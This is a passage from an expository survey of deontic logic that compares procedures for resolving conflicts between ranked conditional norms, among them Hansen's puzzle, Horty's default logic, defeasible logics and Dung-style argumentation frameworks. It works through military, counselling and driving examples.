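3. The Captain's order comes next, so he ought to turn the heat on.
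4. This triggers the Colonel's order, but opening the window would contradict step 2, so Greedy leaves it out.

O'Reilly ends up with the heat on and the window shut, in breach of the highest-ranked order. Lexical priority ranks this outcome last of the four. Greedy reaches it because it fixes the window as shut before the Colonel's order is triggered and never revises that choice.

Reduction starts with a guess about O'Reilly's final obligations and then tests it.

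1. Guess that he ought to turn the heat on and open the window.
2. Winter and this guess together trigger all three orders.
3. Drop the conditions, which leaves "heat on" (1), "window shut" (2) and "window open" (3).
4. Apply these by rank. "Window open" goes in, "window shut" contradicts it and stays out, and "heat on" goes in.
5. The result matches the guess, so the guess passes.

No other guess passes. Guessing "heat on, window shut" fails because it also triggers all three orders, and step 4 then gives "window open". Guessing only "window shut" fails because winter triggers the Captain's order and nothing contradicts it, so the result also includes "heat on". O'Reilly therefore breaks the Major's order.

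Optimization first decides which norms to keep, whether or not the facts have triggered them.

1. Keep the Colonel's order, which O'Reilly can obey.
2. Keep the Major's order too, because he can obey both by leaving the heat off and the window shut.
3. Leave out the Captain's order, because in winter he cannot obey all three.
4. Apply the orders that remain. Winter triggers the Major's, so he ought to keep the window shut. Nothing triggers the Colonel's.

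The norms left after step 3 form a maximal obeyable set, meaning that O'Reilly can obey all of them together but could not if he added another. His only obligation is to keep the window shut, and the Captain's order goes unmet. This is nearly the verdict of lexical priority, except that Optimization does not require the heat to stay off. A soldier who treated its output as complete instructions might keep the window shut and turn the heat on, which would break the Colonel's order.

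To address that gap, Hansen suggests that an act is permissible if it is compatible with obeying every norm in at least one of the preferred sets. By that test, O'Reilly may not turn the heat on, because he could not then obey both the Colonel and the Major. Yet on most of the definitions of obligation that Hansen considers, O'Reilly has no obligation to leave it off. Logicians normally treat "not permitted" and "obligatory not to" as equivalent, but Hansen thinks that conditional norms may require us to distinguish them.

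### Drinking and driving

Hansen presents the same puzzle in a civilian setting. Someone is going to a party. Her mother, whose wishes matter most to her, has said that if she drinks anything she must not drive. Her best friend has said that if she goes to the party she must drive. An acquaintance, who matters least, has said that if she goes she must have a drink with him.

The drink corresponds to the heat, and driving to the shut window. Under a procedure like Greedy, she should drink and drive. Under one like Reduction, she should drink and let someone else drive, although it is her turn. Hansen thinks it is quite clear that she should drive and refuse the drink, and most readers will probably agree.

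He arrived at his own proposal, on which Liao and colleagues base Optimization, by asking why anyone looks for a consistent set of demands. He suggests that the aim is to give the agent directives she can safely follow. She must be able to satisfy all the norms if they have no conditions, but if they have conditions she need only be able to obey them, which she can do by never triggering them. He remarks that a person could be perfectly law-abiding by triggering no legal norm at all, though she might have to live alone on an island. He therefore goes down the ranking and keeps each norm that the agent can obey together with those already kept.

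Hansen tests whether she can obey them by checking whether the corresponding "if … then" sentences could all be true together. He uses these sentences only to choose the norms, so he isn't returning to the reading he rejected. The demands of the norms that the facts trigger still determine what she ought to do. The driver without a licence therefore gets no new obligation to avoid the police.

One of Hansen's objections to procedures like Reduction is that adding a norm at the bottom of the ranking can cancel one above it. Under Reduction, O'Reilly should keep the window shut if the Captain gives no order, but open it once the Captain speaks, so the lowest-ranking officer in effect overrules the Major. In Hansen's example, a doctor orders a woman to wear a scarf if she goes out, her friends would rather she didn't wear one, and her sister, who ranks lowest, wants her to leave the house. The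 sister's wish should not be able to defeat the friends' request. Lexical priority rules out such reversals, since a new norm at the bottom of the list can only break ties.

The Captain's rank makes no difference to Reduction, because no order forbids turning on the heat and so none competes directly with his. Under Optimization, his rank can change the answer. If he outranked the Major, Optimization would keep his order and the Colonel's and drop the Major's, so O'Reilly would turn the heat on and open the window. Greedy would then give the same result. It seems reasonable that if obeying an order forces a breach, that order should need enough rank to justify the breach.

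Procedures that test guesses sometimes find none that passes, which Hansen suggests may be an even more serious problem. In his example, the doctor again says to wear a scarf when going out. The friends, who rank lower, say to go out without a scarf, and an aunt, who ranks lowest, wants a letter. If the agent follows the friends, going out triggers the doctor's order, which defeats theirs. But without the friends' order she has no reason to go out, so the doctor's order no longer applies and nothing opposes the friends. Neither guess passes, so the procedure gives no instruction, not even to write to her aunt. Hansen's method drops the friends' order and keeps the other two.

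Liao and colleagues show how Reduction can also produce two answers. The following case has the same structure as theirs. In winter, O'Reilly is under one order to turn the heat on (1) and another to leave it off (2). If the heat is on, he must post a guard by the boiler (3), and if there is a guard, he must keep the heat on (4). "Heat off" passes the test because only the first two orders apply, and the second outranks the first. "Heat on, guard posted" also passes, because the guard triggers an order to keep the heat on that outranks the order to leave it off. The ranking does not determine which answer to adopt.

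### What did the officers mean?

Hansen concedes that the disagreement may be partly about what people mean by their orders. The mother may have meant simply "don't drink and drive", and the Colonel may have meant "don't leave the heat on with the window shut". Such an order is unconditional, so it applies from the start, and one can comply with the Colonel's by leaving the heat off. If O'Reilly reads the order this way, then under Greedy, Reduction and Optimization alike, he should leave the heat off and the window shut.

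Hansen suggests checking whether preventing the condition would count as doing what the speaker wanted, and whether the contrapositive is acceptable, for instance whether the Colonel wants O'Reilly to turn the heat off if the window is shut. The police example fails both checks, while the mother's order arguably passes both. Hansen does not think these questions are easy and leaves the answers to the reader.

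O'Reilly could also reinterpret the Major's order. The Major would surely not want to contradict a colonel, so he must have meant "keep the window shut unless the heat is on". O'Reilly can then turn the heat on and open the window without breaking any order. Hansen tests this reasoning on a factory trainee. The director has put up a sign telling workers to press a red button if a light flashes, but the foreman tells the trainee never to press it. A colleague suggests short-circuiting the light for fun. The trainee decides that the foreman can't have meant to contradict the director, so he makes the light flash and presses the button. He will probably lose his job. Judges do reinterpret norms to make them fit together, as Hansen notes, but this trainee created the conflict that his interpretation was meant to remove.

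Liao and colleagues set such questions aside and work only with the orders as given. That is reasonable when comparing procedures, but a person who can ask the Colonel what he meant should do so.

### Horty's court-martial

Horty thinks that O'Reilly should turn the heat on and open the window. In a 2006 draft that Hansen quotes, Horty reasons from what would happen at a court-martial. O'Reilly must obey each order exactly as issued, and the only acceptable excuse for disobeying one is that obeying it would involve disobeying an officer of equal or higher rank. If he turns the heat on and opens the window, he disobeys only the Major, and he has an excuse because shutting the window would mean disobeying the Colonel.

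Hansen accepts the principle but thinks that Horty misapplies it. While the heat is off, O'Reilly can obey the Major without disobeying the Colonel. Obeying both of these higher officers becomes impossible only after he follows the Captain's order and turns on the heat. Hansen concludes that O'Reilly has an excuse for disobeying only the Captain.

The principle seems to allow both outcomes. If O'Reilly leaves the heat off and the window shut, he can say that turning the heat on would have forced him to disobey either the Colonel or the Major. If he turns it on and opens the window, he can say that shutting the window would now mean disobeying the Colonel. The first excuse depends on what obeying an order would lead to, and the second on what the order directly contradicts. Only Greedy's outcome has no excuse, because nobody outranks the Colonel. A court-martial could therefore acquit O'Reilly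 in either case without settling what he should have done, and a ranking may still favour the outcome in which he disobeys only the Captain.

Horty's formal theory leads to the verdict he defends. Parent (2011), in *Moral particularism in the light of deontic logic*, explains its central idea, the "proper scenario", as a set of norms that gives the agent binding reasons. A norm in this set must be triggered, must not contradict what the others in the set require, and must not be defeated by a stronger triggered norm. The Captain's and the Colonel's orders together meet these conditions. The Captain's and the Major's don't, because turning on the heat triggers the Colonel's order, which defeats the Major's. The Major's order alone isn't enough either, because nothing contradicts or defeats the Captain's order, so the set has to include it.

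Liao and colleagues derive Reduction from a method that the computer scientists Gerhard Brewka and Thomas Eiter proposed in 1999 for logic programs, which are lists of rules that a computer uses to draw conclusions. They rewrite the puzzle as a program in which it is winter and each order takes effect if its condition holds, unless there is proof of the opposite. Without the ranks, the program has two solutions. The heat is on in both, but the window is open in one and shut in the other. Brewka and Eiter's method uses the ranks to choose between them and selects the one with the open window.

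No solution leaves the heat off, because no rule in the program gives a reason to leave it off. The ranks apply only after the program has excluded the outcome that lexical priority prefers. Horty's theory likewise requires O'Reilly to follow the Captain's order because no other order directly opposes it.

This makes more sense for some kinds of reasoning than for others. Hansen also describes a version of the puzzle about beliefs. According to physics, lightning won't strike someone in a car. A coroner reports that it struck a certain man, and a neighbour, the least reliable of the three sources, says that the man must have been drinking and driving. Nearly everyone would doubt the neighbour. But if the physics is treated as the strongest of three defeasible rules, then on Horty's theory we should accept the neighbour's story and reject the coroner's report, because the story implies that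 the man was in a car, and the physics then rules out the lightning strike.

Parent asks whether reasons for action work in the same way as reasons for belief, and a defender of Horty could appeal to a difference between them here. The neighbour's word cannot change whether lightning struck the man, but O'Reilly can change what the Colonel's order requires of him by turning on the heat. Parent also develops a variant of Horty's theory in input/output logic, which agrees with the original in simple cases but can differ when more than two norms conflict.

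### Obeying orders and avoiding situations

Liao and colleagues describe how each of the three procedures behaves and let users choose according to the application, without claiming that any of them is the right logic. They point out that Greedy is efficient to compute, whereas computing the other two by translating them into competing arguments can be slow for large sets of norms. Speed is a poor reason to recommend breaking the highest-ranking order, but Greedy may describe quite well what happens to someone who follows orders as they come in and cannot foresee what they will lead to.

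The three procedures disagree only when O'Reilly can decide whether the heat goes on. If the heat is stuck on, the Colonel's order applies whatever he does, and all three procedures require him to open the window. If the boiler is broken, all three require him to keep the window shut. When he does control the heat, Reduction works out which orders prevail once he has carried out every order that nothing directly opposes, while Optimization takes into account that he can avoid a clash between his superiors by leaving the heat off. That possibility matters to an agent who wants the least bad action, because leaving the heat off is one of her options.

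Hansen makes the same point with a pacifist who believes he must defend himself if someone attacks him. A friend asks him to provoke a man who will then attack him. Self-defence ranks above his pacifism, and his pacifism ranks above the friend's request. On Horty's reasoning, the pacifist may provoke the man and fight, with the excuse that self-defence took priority. Hansen thinks the pacifist would rightly feel guilty, because he should not have provoked the man.

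Avoiding the condition that triggers a norm is not always acceptable. Suppose a counsellor is subject to three norms. The highest-ranked requires her to inform the police if her notes contain a threat, the second requires confidentiality, and the lowest, an office rule, requires her to write down every threat a client makes. When a client threatens his brother, Optimization keeps the two higher norms and drops the office rule. She can then leave her notebook blank and tell nobody, and lexical priority recommends that she do so. Reduction requires her to write the threat down and inform the police, which seems much better.

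This case has the same structure as O'Reilly's, so the ranking and the conditions can't explain why the answers seem so different, but the purpose of the highest norm can. The Colonel dislikes stuffy rooms, so he has nothing to complain about if the heat is off. The rule about informing the police exists to protect people like the brother, who is in just as much danger if the notebook is blank. The drafter of such a rule can prevent the evasion by making the threat itself the condition. The client's words then trigger the rule, and the counsellor should inform the police under all three procedures.

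## How do defeasible logics let one norm defeat another?

Nobody can foresee every case in which a rule ought to give way, so people usually state rules in general terms and deal with exceptions as they come up. Defeasible logics formalize reasoning with such rules. The conclusion of a defeasible rule holds unless an exception or a competing rule defeats it, so a reasoner who learns a new fact may have to withdraw a conclusion. The best-known family of these logics goes back to the logician Donald Nute, and Guido Governatori and others have adapted it to legal norms.

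### Facts, rules and superiority

A theory in this tradition has five parts:

- **Facts** are statements that the reasoner treats as beyond dispute, such as "the client has made a threat".
- **Strict rules** have no exceptions. "Whoever warns the brother reveals what the client said" is a strict rule.
- **Defeasible rules** hold unless something defeats them, for example "if a client threatens someone, warn that person".
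- **Defeaters** can block a conclusion but cannot establish one. "If the client has signed a waiver, silence may be unnecessary" blocks the conclusion that the counsellor must stay silent, but does not require her to speak.
- The **superiority relation** states which of two conflicting rules wins.

Governatori and Mullins, in *Deontic Closure and Conflict in Legal Reasoning*, give a test for deriving an obligation that fits several of these logics. Someone ought to do A if both of the following conditions hold:

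1. There is an applicable rule that requires A, meaning a rule whose conditions are true.
2. Every rule against A is either inapplicable or weaker than some applicable rule that requires A.

The test favours objectors, because a claim that there is an obligation fails if even one opposing rule is left unanswered.

### The counsellor's four rules

The counsellor's four norms become four defeasible rules:

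- r1: If a client threatens someone, warn that person.
- r2: If he said it in confidence, do not warn that person.
- r3: If you promised to tell nobody, do not warn that person.
- r4: If the office is closed, do not warn that person.

All four rules are applicable. Rule r1 requires the warning, and the other three oppose it. If r1 is superior to each of them, it defeats all three, so she ought to warn the brother. Nobody can derive the opposite, because r1 is applicable and no rule is superior to it.

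Suppose that nobody has stated which rule is superior. The duty to warn fails the test because r2, r3 and r4 are unanswered, and the duty not to warn fails because r1 is unanswered, so she has no duty either way. The result is the same if r1 is superior to r2 and r3 but unranked against r4. As with rulebooks, one unranked norm, even a trivial one, can prevent a verdict.

Governatori and Mullins argue that in an unresolved conflict of this kind, both acting and not acting are permitted. Other legal rules may depend on whether an act was permitted, so a judge applying them cannot leave the matter open. This approach is sensible for a court, but it gives a counsellor with four conflicting norms the same permissions as a counsellor with none.

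The three weaker rules cannot combine against r1, however many more are added, because the test compares r1 with one opponent at a time. Lexical priority also prevents lesser norms from combining, whereas under violation costs of 5, 3, 2 and 1 the three lesser norms together outweighed the first. Someone who thinks the three reasons together should win has to add another rule, such as "if a warning would break a confidence, a promise and an office rule, do not warn", and make it superior to r1.

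### Team defeat

Rules on the same side can still share out their opponents. Suppose that r1 is superior to r2 and r3 but unranked against r4, and that a recent office memo adds a fifth rule:

- r5: In an emergency, contact relatives directly.

The memo replaces older office procedure, so r5 is superior to r4, but not to r2 or r3. Each of the three opposing rules is weaker than at least one of r1 and r5, so the counsellor ought to warn the brother, even though neither r1 nor r5 defeats all three alone. Logicians call this team defeat. Some defeasible logics instead require a single rule that defeats every opponent, and in those she would have no duty to warn.

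Team defeat seems right in this case, since every objection to the warning has an answer. If r2 is also superior to r5, the memo loses to confidentiality, but that is no reason to ignore the memo, because confidentiality itself loses to r1. Team defeat may look less convincing in this version because the memo helps to justify the warning despite that loss.

The superiority relation must not contain a cycle, though. If r4 were also superior to r1, r4 would defeat r1 and r2 would defeat r5, so the rules against warning would pass the test as well. The counsellor would then be obliged both to warn the brother and not to warn him.

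### Rules about different acts

The norm about confidences originally forbade her to reveal the secret, whereas r2 forbids her to warn the brother. Deriving the second prohibition from the first requires inheritance, which applies because warning him would reveal the secret.

Governatori and Mullins reject inheritance as a law of logic for legal obligations but accept it as a defeasible rule of interpretation. In one example, a norm forbids campers in a forest to light fires of any sort, and another requires park rangers to light their fires with a gas burner. A ranger who is camping seems to have both duties, and the duties seem to conflict. Governatori and Mullins explain why by using the defeasible rule to infer from the ban on fires that the ranger ought not to light a gas burner. This conflicts directly with the second norm, and the ranking of the two norms decides which prevails.

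They treat a conflict differently if the norms require separate acts that merely can't both be done. In one English case, a company had planned to use the ships *Super Servant 1* and *Super Servant 2* to perform two contracts. The second ship sank, and the company could not perform both contracts with the first. The court held that it had broken the contract it abandoned and ordered it to pay damages. Governatori and Mullins conclude that both obligations were in force. If the two had blocked each other, as r1 and r2 do when they are unranked, the company would have had no duty to perform either contract, and it would be hard to explain why it owed damages.

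This is a good reason not to let every conflict cancel the duties involved. But the distinction between the two kinds of conflict depends partly on wording, which should not determine whether an agent has two duties or none. A drafter could describe the company's duties as "use the remaining ship for the first contract" and "do not use it for the first contract", which would conflict directly and so block each other.

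### Where superiority comes from

Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2024), in *A Defeasible Deontic Calculus for Resolving Norm Conflicts*, name three tests that researchers commonly use to rank norms in systems of interacting software agents. All three are also old legal maxims, and lawyers still use their Latin names:

- **Specificity** (*lex specialis*): the more specific norm wins.
- **Recency** (*lex posterior*): the later norm wins.
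- **Authority** (*lex superior*): the norm from the higher authority wins.

A logic can be used to derive some of this ranking. In van der Torre and Tan's *An Update Semantics for Prima Facie Obligations*, the reasoner ranks possible situations in pairs. The norm "do not speed" gives strength 1 to the preference for not speeding. The norm "speed if that will prevent a disaster" has a narrower condition and gives strength 2 to the opposite preference when a disaster threatens. The driver should therefore speed to prevent a disaster, but the general norm still applies at other times.

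One rule is more specific than another if its condition implies the other's but not the reverse. None of the counsellor's four conditions implies another, so specificity does not help her. Authority might help, since a statutory duty to warn would normally prevail over an office rule, but neither test determines how much authority a personal promise has.

The tests can disagree. Suppose a professional code has long required counsellors to keep everything confidential, and a new office circular tells them to phone any relative whom a client threatens. The circular is more specific and more recent, but the code has more authority. Legal systems usually check authority first, because otherwise a junior official could write exceptions into a statute. If a later general law conflicts with an earlier specific one of equal authority, a traditional maxim favours the specific law. Courts treat this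 as a presumption, which clear evidence that the legislature intended otherwise can defeat.

Olson and colleagues take a more radical view. They call specificity "a red herring" and argue that recency decides every real conflict. Their calculus tracks the wishes of one person who keeps giving instructions, such as a sister in her kitchen, and it relies on inheritance, so someone who must help cook must also help. A prohibition passes to more specific acts, so someone who must not cook must not cook vegetables. The results are as follows:

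- "You must cook" and "you cannot cook vegetables" don't conflict, because one can cook something else. The specific prohibition stands, whichever instruction came first.
- If she says "you cannot cook vegetables" and later "you must help cook vegetables", the later instruction makes an exception. Helping is now obligatory, but the ban still covers other ways of cooking vegetables.
- If she gives the same two instructions in the opposite order, the ban cancels the earlier obligation completely.

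The first result is a useful correction, because some cases in which a specific norm seems to defeat a general one involve no conflict. But Olson and colleagues compare how specific the acts are, and the specificity of the conditions under which a norm applies also matters. Suppose a driving instructor says "if speeding will prevent a disaster, speed" and a minute later says "do not speed". In Olson and colleagues' calculus, the second instruction cancels the first even when a disaster threatens. Van der Torre and Tan's logic keeps the exception whichever instruction comes first, as most learners surely would.

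Recency makes most sense when one person changes her mind. Olson and colleagues note that Horty, whose concerns were closer to legal theory, treated norms as a set in no particular order. Olson and colleagues name authority among the common tests but don't model it, and they leave conflicts between the norms of different people and institutions to future work. The counsellor's norms come from just such a mix of people and institutions, so she would learn very little from knowing which is newest.

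### Reasoning about priorities

In Horty, in *Developing Default Logic as a Theory of Reasons*, the ranking itself becomes something to reason about. A default is a rule that lets one draw a conclusion in the absence of a good enough reason against it, and a reason is the condition of a default that the facts trigger. The client's threat is a reason to warn the brother because a default connects the two. Horty adds defaults whose conclusions are about which other defaults are stronger. The counsellor could use three of them:

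- According to the office handbook, confidentiality (r2) is stronger than the duty to warn (r1).
- According to a statute, the duty to warn is stronger than confidentiality.
- A statute's ranking is stronger than a handbook's.

The third default defeats the handbook's ranking. The statute's ranking then makes r1 stronger than r2, so she ought to warn the brother. Adding a default about which test matters more can resolve the disagreement between authority and specificity in the same way. This does not guarantee an answer. If nobody can rank the handbook against the statute, Horty's theory allows two sets of conclusions, called extensions, one in which she ought to warn the brother and one in which she ought not to.

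In *Reasons as Defaults*, a review of Horty's 2012 book of the same name, Thomason explains Horty's two ways of deriving obligations from such a result. On the credulous reading, an agent ought to do whatever at least one extension supports, so obligations can conflict. The sceptical reading prevents these conflicts by counting only what every extension supports as obligatory. Thomason also raises a harder problem about where defaults come from. People have to learn most of their rules, and he doubts anyone can say how evidence against a rule differs from evidence of an exception to it.

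### Reasons that exclude other reasons

One reason can defeat another by excluding it from consideration, without outweighing it. Horty takes an example from the philosopher Joseph Raz, in which Colin is deciding whether to send his son to a private school. The school offers a good education, but sending him there would undermine public education. Colin has promised to consider only his son's interests. The promise is a reason to leave public education out of the decision, rather than a reason for or against the school. Raz called this an exclusionary reason.

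Horty represents exclusion with a default whose conclusion is that another default is "out". The facts can then no longer trigger the excluded default, so it cannot support or defeat anything. An excluding default can itself be excluded. For example, an object's looking red is normally a reason to think that it is red. It stops being a reason for someone who has taken a drug that makes everything look red, but becomes one again if they have also taken an antidote.

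Several philosophers have suggested that excluding a reason is only an extreme way of weakening it, as if its weight fell to zero. Horty once built such a theory himself, but he objects that, on this view, excluding a reason also excludes every weaker one. Suppose a captain orders a soldier to do something, a major orders him not to, and a colonel orders him to ignore the major. The soldier should obey the captain, even though the captain's order is weaker than the major's.

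Sometimes, when a reason is excluded, a weaker reason should be excluded too. Suppose one mathematician claims to have proved a conjecture, a more reliable one claims to have disproved it, and a third, even more reliable, says the second is too unreliable to trust. Nobody should then believe the first either. Horty handles this case by adding the premise that whatever excludes one reason excludes all weaker ones. His theory can therefore represent both this case and the one where the weaker reason survives, whereas treating exclusion as a loss of strength fits only this one.

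The counsellor can also use exclusion to deal with the office rule. If her employer has told staff to disregard office procedure when someone is in danger, r4 is excluded and r1 does not need to outrank it. The promise still counts, because the instruction excludes only office procedure. Horty even allows a weaker norm to exclude a stronger one, unless the stronger one is protected. For example, a captain should not be able to exclude a colonel's order by telling soldiers to ignore it.

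### Writing the exception into the norm

One alternative to ranking two norms is to write the exception into the norm that should lose, as Donagan did. In *A Logic for Default Deontic Reasoning*, Piazza and Sabatini (2025) give each norm conditions that must hold and constraints that block the norm if they fail. In one example, a general norm forbids killing a dog called Fido, but a narrower norm requires killing him if he is attacking a child. They make the narrower norm prevail by adding a constraint to the general norm that Fido is not attacking a child.

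Each line of a derivation lists the conditions and constraints it depends on. The derivation is a proof if every line respects them. Otherwise it is only a "paraproof", which follows the rules of inference but does not establish its conclusion. When Fido is attacking a child, one can still write a derivation of the duty not to kill Fido, but the listed conditions and constraints show that it is a paraproof.

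Piazza and Sabatini's main advance is to let a reasoner check an obligation by inspecting its derivation, without first constructing the extensions. They prove that an obligation has a proof exactly when it belongs to at least one extension, so their logic is credulous. They apply it to Plato's *Euthyphro*, in which a man prosecutes his father for murder although tradition forbids dishonouring a parent. Each duty has its own proof, but the derivation that combines them is a paraproof. The logic therefore blocks agglomeration here while keeping both obligations.

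The method is also laborious, because someone has to compare the norms in pairs and write the condition of each more specific norm into the more general one. A list of 200 norms contains 19,900 pairs. Piazza and Sabatini leave explicit priorities to future work, partly because priorities remove a property that they use. In their system, adding a norm can create new extensions but never destroys support for an existing obligation. With priorities, a new norm that outranks an old one can destroy that support.

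### Is a defeated norm broken?

So far, calling a norm defeated has meant only that it doesn't determine what the agent ought to do. The norm may have applied to her and been overridden, or it may not have applied to her in this case at all. Both happen, so a logic that represents only one of them will misdescribe some cases.

Piazza and Sabatini discuss a norm against eating with one's fingers that has an exception for asparagus. A guest who eats asparagus with her fingers has broken no norm and owes her host no explanation. Similarly, Governatori and Mullins describe a tax law under which anyone who lives in Italy for more than 183 consecutive days in a year must pay tax there on their worldwide income. Another section exempts citizens of countries with a tax treaty who keep their fiscal residence in those countries. A resident who qualifies for the exemption has no duty to pay, not even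 one that a stronger duty overrides.

Van der Torre and Tan consider someone who has promised to go to a birthday party but must save a child from drowning. Like Ross, they hold that her prima facie obligation to go to the party is still in force. She violates it by saving the child, so even the best available choice falls short of the ideal. They distinguish this kind of obligation from those that hold only "normally", which unusual circumstances can cancel completely.

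The two kinds of norm behave differently when the stronger duty no longer applies. Suppose the counsellor finds that nobody can reach the brother. If the threat had only overridden confidentiality, the duty of confidentiality applies again, and she must not tell her colleague. Van der Torre and Tan call this reinstatement. But if the norm was "keep confidences unless the client has made a threat", the exception still applies because the client has still made a threat. The norm would then not stop her from gossiping about the client. The drafter could prevent this by limiting the exception to disclosures that protect somebody, but would have to foresee the problem.

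Sometimes reinstatement would be wrong. In an example that van der Torre and Tan take from Henry Prakken and Marek Sergot, the rules for a holiday cottage forbid fences but require a white fence if there is a dog. The dog's presence removes the ban, and the ban does not return just because the owner cannot put up a white fence.

### Exceptions and violations

Neither kind of defeat is the same as violating a norm that nothing overrides. Van der Torre and Tan (1995), in *Cancelling and overshadowing*, say that another obligation can cancel an obligation, whereas a violation only overshadows it. They later illustrated the difference with three norms for a driver:

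- Do not speed.
- If speeding will prevent a disaster, speed.
- If you are speeding, speed safely.

A driver is speeding safely. If a disaster threatens, the second norm overrides the ban on speeding. Otherwise, she has violated the ban and should pay the penalty, even though she is complying with the third norm, which tells her how to behave given that she is speeding but does not excuse the speeding. The third norm has a narrower condition than the ban, and following it involves speeding. A logic that always let the more specific norm win would therefore wrongly exempt every careful speeder from the ban and its penalty.

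Van der Torre and Tan avoid this by comparing the outcomes still open to the driver with those that her own actions have ruled out. They hold fixed whatever she could not control. She has violated an all-things-considered obligation if, for every outcome still open, she has ruled out a better one.

| Situation | Better outcome that she ruled out | Verdict on speeding safely |
|---|---|---|
| No disaster threatens | Not speeding | Violation |
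| A disaster threatens through no fault of hers | None | Exception |
| She created the threat of disaster | No threat and no speeding | Violation |

The agent's control matters, as the last row shows. Once she has created the danger, she ought to speed, but she cannot use the emergency to excuse her conduct as a whole. The same reasoning supports Hansen's view of the pacifist who provokes an attack.

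A logic that doesn't distinguish exceptions from violations may be unable to derive penalties. Piazza and Sabatini describe a norm that imposes a fine on anyone who double-parks when she ought not to. Deriving the fine requires showing both that she double-parked and that the ban was in force. If a logic discarded a norm as soon as the facts contradicted it, violating the ban would remove the ground for the fine. In *DefDiode*, Tan and van der Torre (1995) separated exceptions from violations by using two rankings of situations, one by how ideal they are and one by how normal they are. But they later concluded that logics with such double rankings cannot reinstate an overridden duty and so don't work for prima facie obligations.

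The logics of Nute and Governatori keep the losing rules in the theory, but the conclusion "warn the brother" does not include them. A counsellor who promised silence and one who promised nothing reach the same conclusion, although only the first has broken her word. A reasoner can recover the difference by listing the applicable rules that lost, but must then judge which of them were really overridden. The office rule may never have been meant for emergencies, in which case the counsellor has broken nothing by ignoring it. But the client did rely on her promise, and it is hard to see how the threat could change the fact that she made it.

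## What changes when norms are treated as competing arguments?

If the counsellor uses a defeasible logic, her answer is "warn the brother" and omits the three rules that lost. Formal argumentation keeps those rules in the analysis. Each norm that applies to a case supplies an argument for or against an action. The reasoner records which arguments attack which, then works out which she can accept together. The usual model is the argumentation framework that the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung published in 1995.

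### Attack and defence

A framework consists of a set of arguments and a list of the attacks between them. Dung left out everything else, including what the arguments say. His definitions build on one another:

- A set of arguments is **conflict-free** if no member attacks a member.
- A set **defends** an argument if some member of the set attacks each of that argument's attackers.
- A set is **complete** if it is conflict-free, defends all its members and contains every argument that it defends.

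There may be several complete sets, and the following kinds of extension differ in which sets they pick out:

- The **grounded extension** is the smallest complete set. To find it, one accepts the arguments that nothing attacks, discards whatever they attack, and repeats the process with what remains.
- A **preferred extension** is a complete set that is not part of a larger one.
- A **stable extension** is a conflict-free set that attacks every argument outside it.

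The counsellor's norms give four arguments:

- a1: She should warn the brother, because the client threatened him.
- a2: She should not, because the client spoke in confidence.
- a3: She should not, because she promised to tell nobody.
- a4: She should not, because the office is closed.

Argument a1 attacks the other three, and each of them attacks a1. Since every argument has an attacker, the grounded extension is empty. There are two preferred extensions, {a1} and {a2, a3, a4}, and both are also stable. Their sizes don't matter, because an extension is preferred if no other argument can be added to it. A cautious reasoner who accepts only the grounded extension therefore has no view about the warning, while one who looks at the preferred extensions finds two defensible views.

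A counterargument that nobody disputes can permanently remove an argument. Suppose we add an argument, a5, that a caretaker has just opened the office. It attacks a4, and nothing attacks a5, so the grounded extension is now {a5}. But a2 and a3 still conflict with a1, so the counsellor is no closer to a decision.

Priorities break the tie. Liao and colleagues count an attack as a defeat only if the attacking argument is at least as strong as its target. If n1 ranks first, a1 defeats a2, a3 and a4, and none of them defeats a1, so {a1} is the only extension of any kind. Lexical priority and the defeasible logics give the same result.

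If the office rule has the same rank as n1, there is no longer a verdict, as with rulebooks and defeasible logics. The set {a2, a3, a4} is then again a preferred extension, because a4 defends a2 and a3, even though a1 is stronger than either.

Some sets of arguments have no stable extension. Suppose three arguments form a ring, in which the first defeats the second, the second defeats the third and the third defeats the first. A fourth argument, about something unrelated, is not defeated by any other. The grounded extension and the only preferred extension both contain just the fourth argument. But there is no stable extension, so someone who relies on stable extensions gets no advice even about the unrelated matter. Hansen complained of a similar failure in a procedure that could not support the conclusion that a woman should write to her aunt.

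### How strong is a chain of norms?

Each of the counsellor's arguments uses one norm. When following one norm triggers another, an argument becomes a chain, and a ranking of norms does not yet settle how strong the chain is. There are two common principles:

- **Weakest link:** a chain is as strong as its lowest-ranking norm. When comparing two chains, Liao and colleagues ignore any norms that both contain.
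- **Last link:** a chain is as strong as the norm that yields its conclusion.

The two principles give different answers about whether Corporal O'Reilly ought to open the window. The argument for opening it uses the Captain's order about the heat (rank 1) and then the Colonel's order about the window (rank 3). The argument for keeping it shut uses only the Major's order (rank 2). The argument for opening it has strength 1 under the weakest-link principle, so it loses, but strength 3 under the last-link principle, so it wins. Nothing attacks the argument for turning on the heat, so O'Reilly ought to turn it on under both principles.

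These match the results of Greedy and Reduction. Liao and colleagues prove that if every norm has a different rank, the weakest-link principle with stable extensions always yields the same obligations as Greedy, and the last-link principle yields the same as Reduction.

Neither principle yields Optimization, which drops the Captain's order although no argument contradicts it. Liao and colleagues therefore extend the weakest-link principle so that an argument that defeats a chain also defeats every argument relying on the chain's weakest norm. The Major's argument then defeats the argument for turning on the heat, leaving only the obligation to keep the window shut.

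This repair needs an addition when two conflicting chains share their weakest norm. Suppose O'Reilly has an order to turn on the heat (1), an order to open the window if the heat is on (2), and an order to shut it if the heat is on (3). He can obey the two higher orders by leaving the heat off, so Optimization drops the lowest and leaves him with no obligations. But the argument for shutting the window cannot remove the order to turn on the heat, because it relies on that order. Liao and colleagues add an auxiliary argument to remove it, which makes the proof work, but the argument has no content and no officer could give it as a reason.

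The results also depend on no two norms having the same rank. Suppose one captain orders O'Reilly to turn on the heat and another, of equal rank, orders him to open the window. Two higher orders, equal in rank to each other, are to shut the window if the heat is on and to turn off the heat if the window is open. Greedy gives two answers, and in each he obeys one captain and one of the higher orders. The weakest-link principle also allows a third, in which he obeys both captains and breaks both higher orders.

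The choice of principle also determines whether anybody protects the brother when the counsellor must write down threats and inform the police of any threat in her notes. Under the last-link principle, she does both. Under the weakest-link principle, the argument for informing the police is only as strong as the office rule about writing threats down. That rule ranks below confidentiality, so she writes down the threat and tells nobody.

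### Audiences that rank values differently

A single ranking is also unrealistic when several people have to judge the same case. Trevor Bench-Capon's value-based frameworks allow for different rankings by attaching a value to each argument and defining an audience as a ranking of those values. An attack succeeds for an audience unless that audience ranks the attacked argument's value above the attacking argument's value.

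Suppose a1 promotes safety, a2 and a3 promote trust, and a4 promotes good order in the office. An audience that puts safety first accepts only a1. An audience that ranks trust above safety accepts a2, a3 and a4. An audience that ranks office order above safety and safety above trust also accepts those three, because a4 then defeats a1 and defends a2 and a3.

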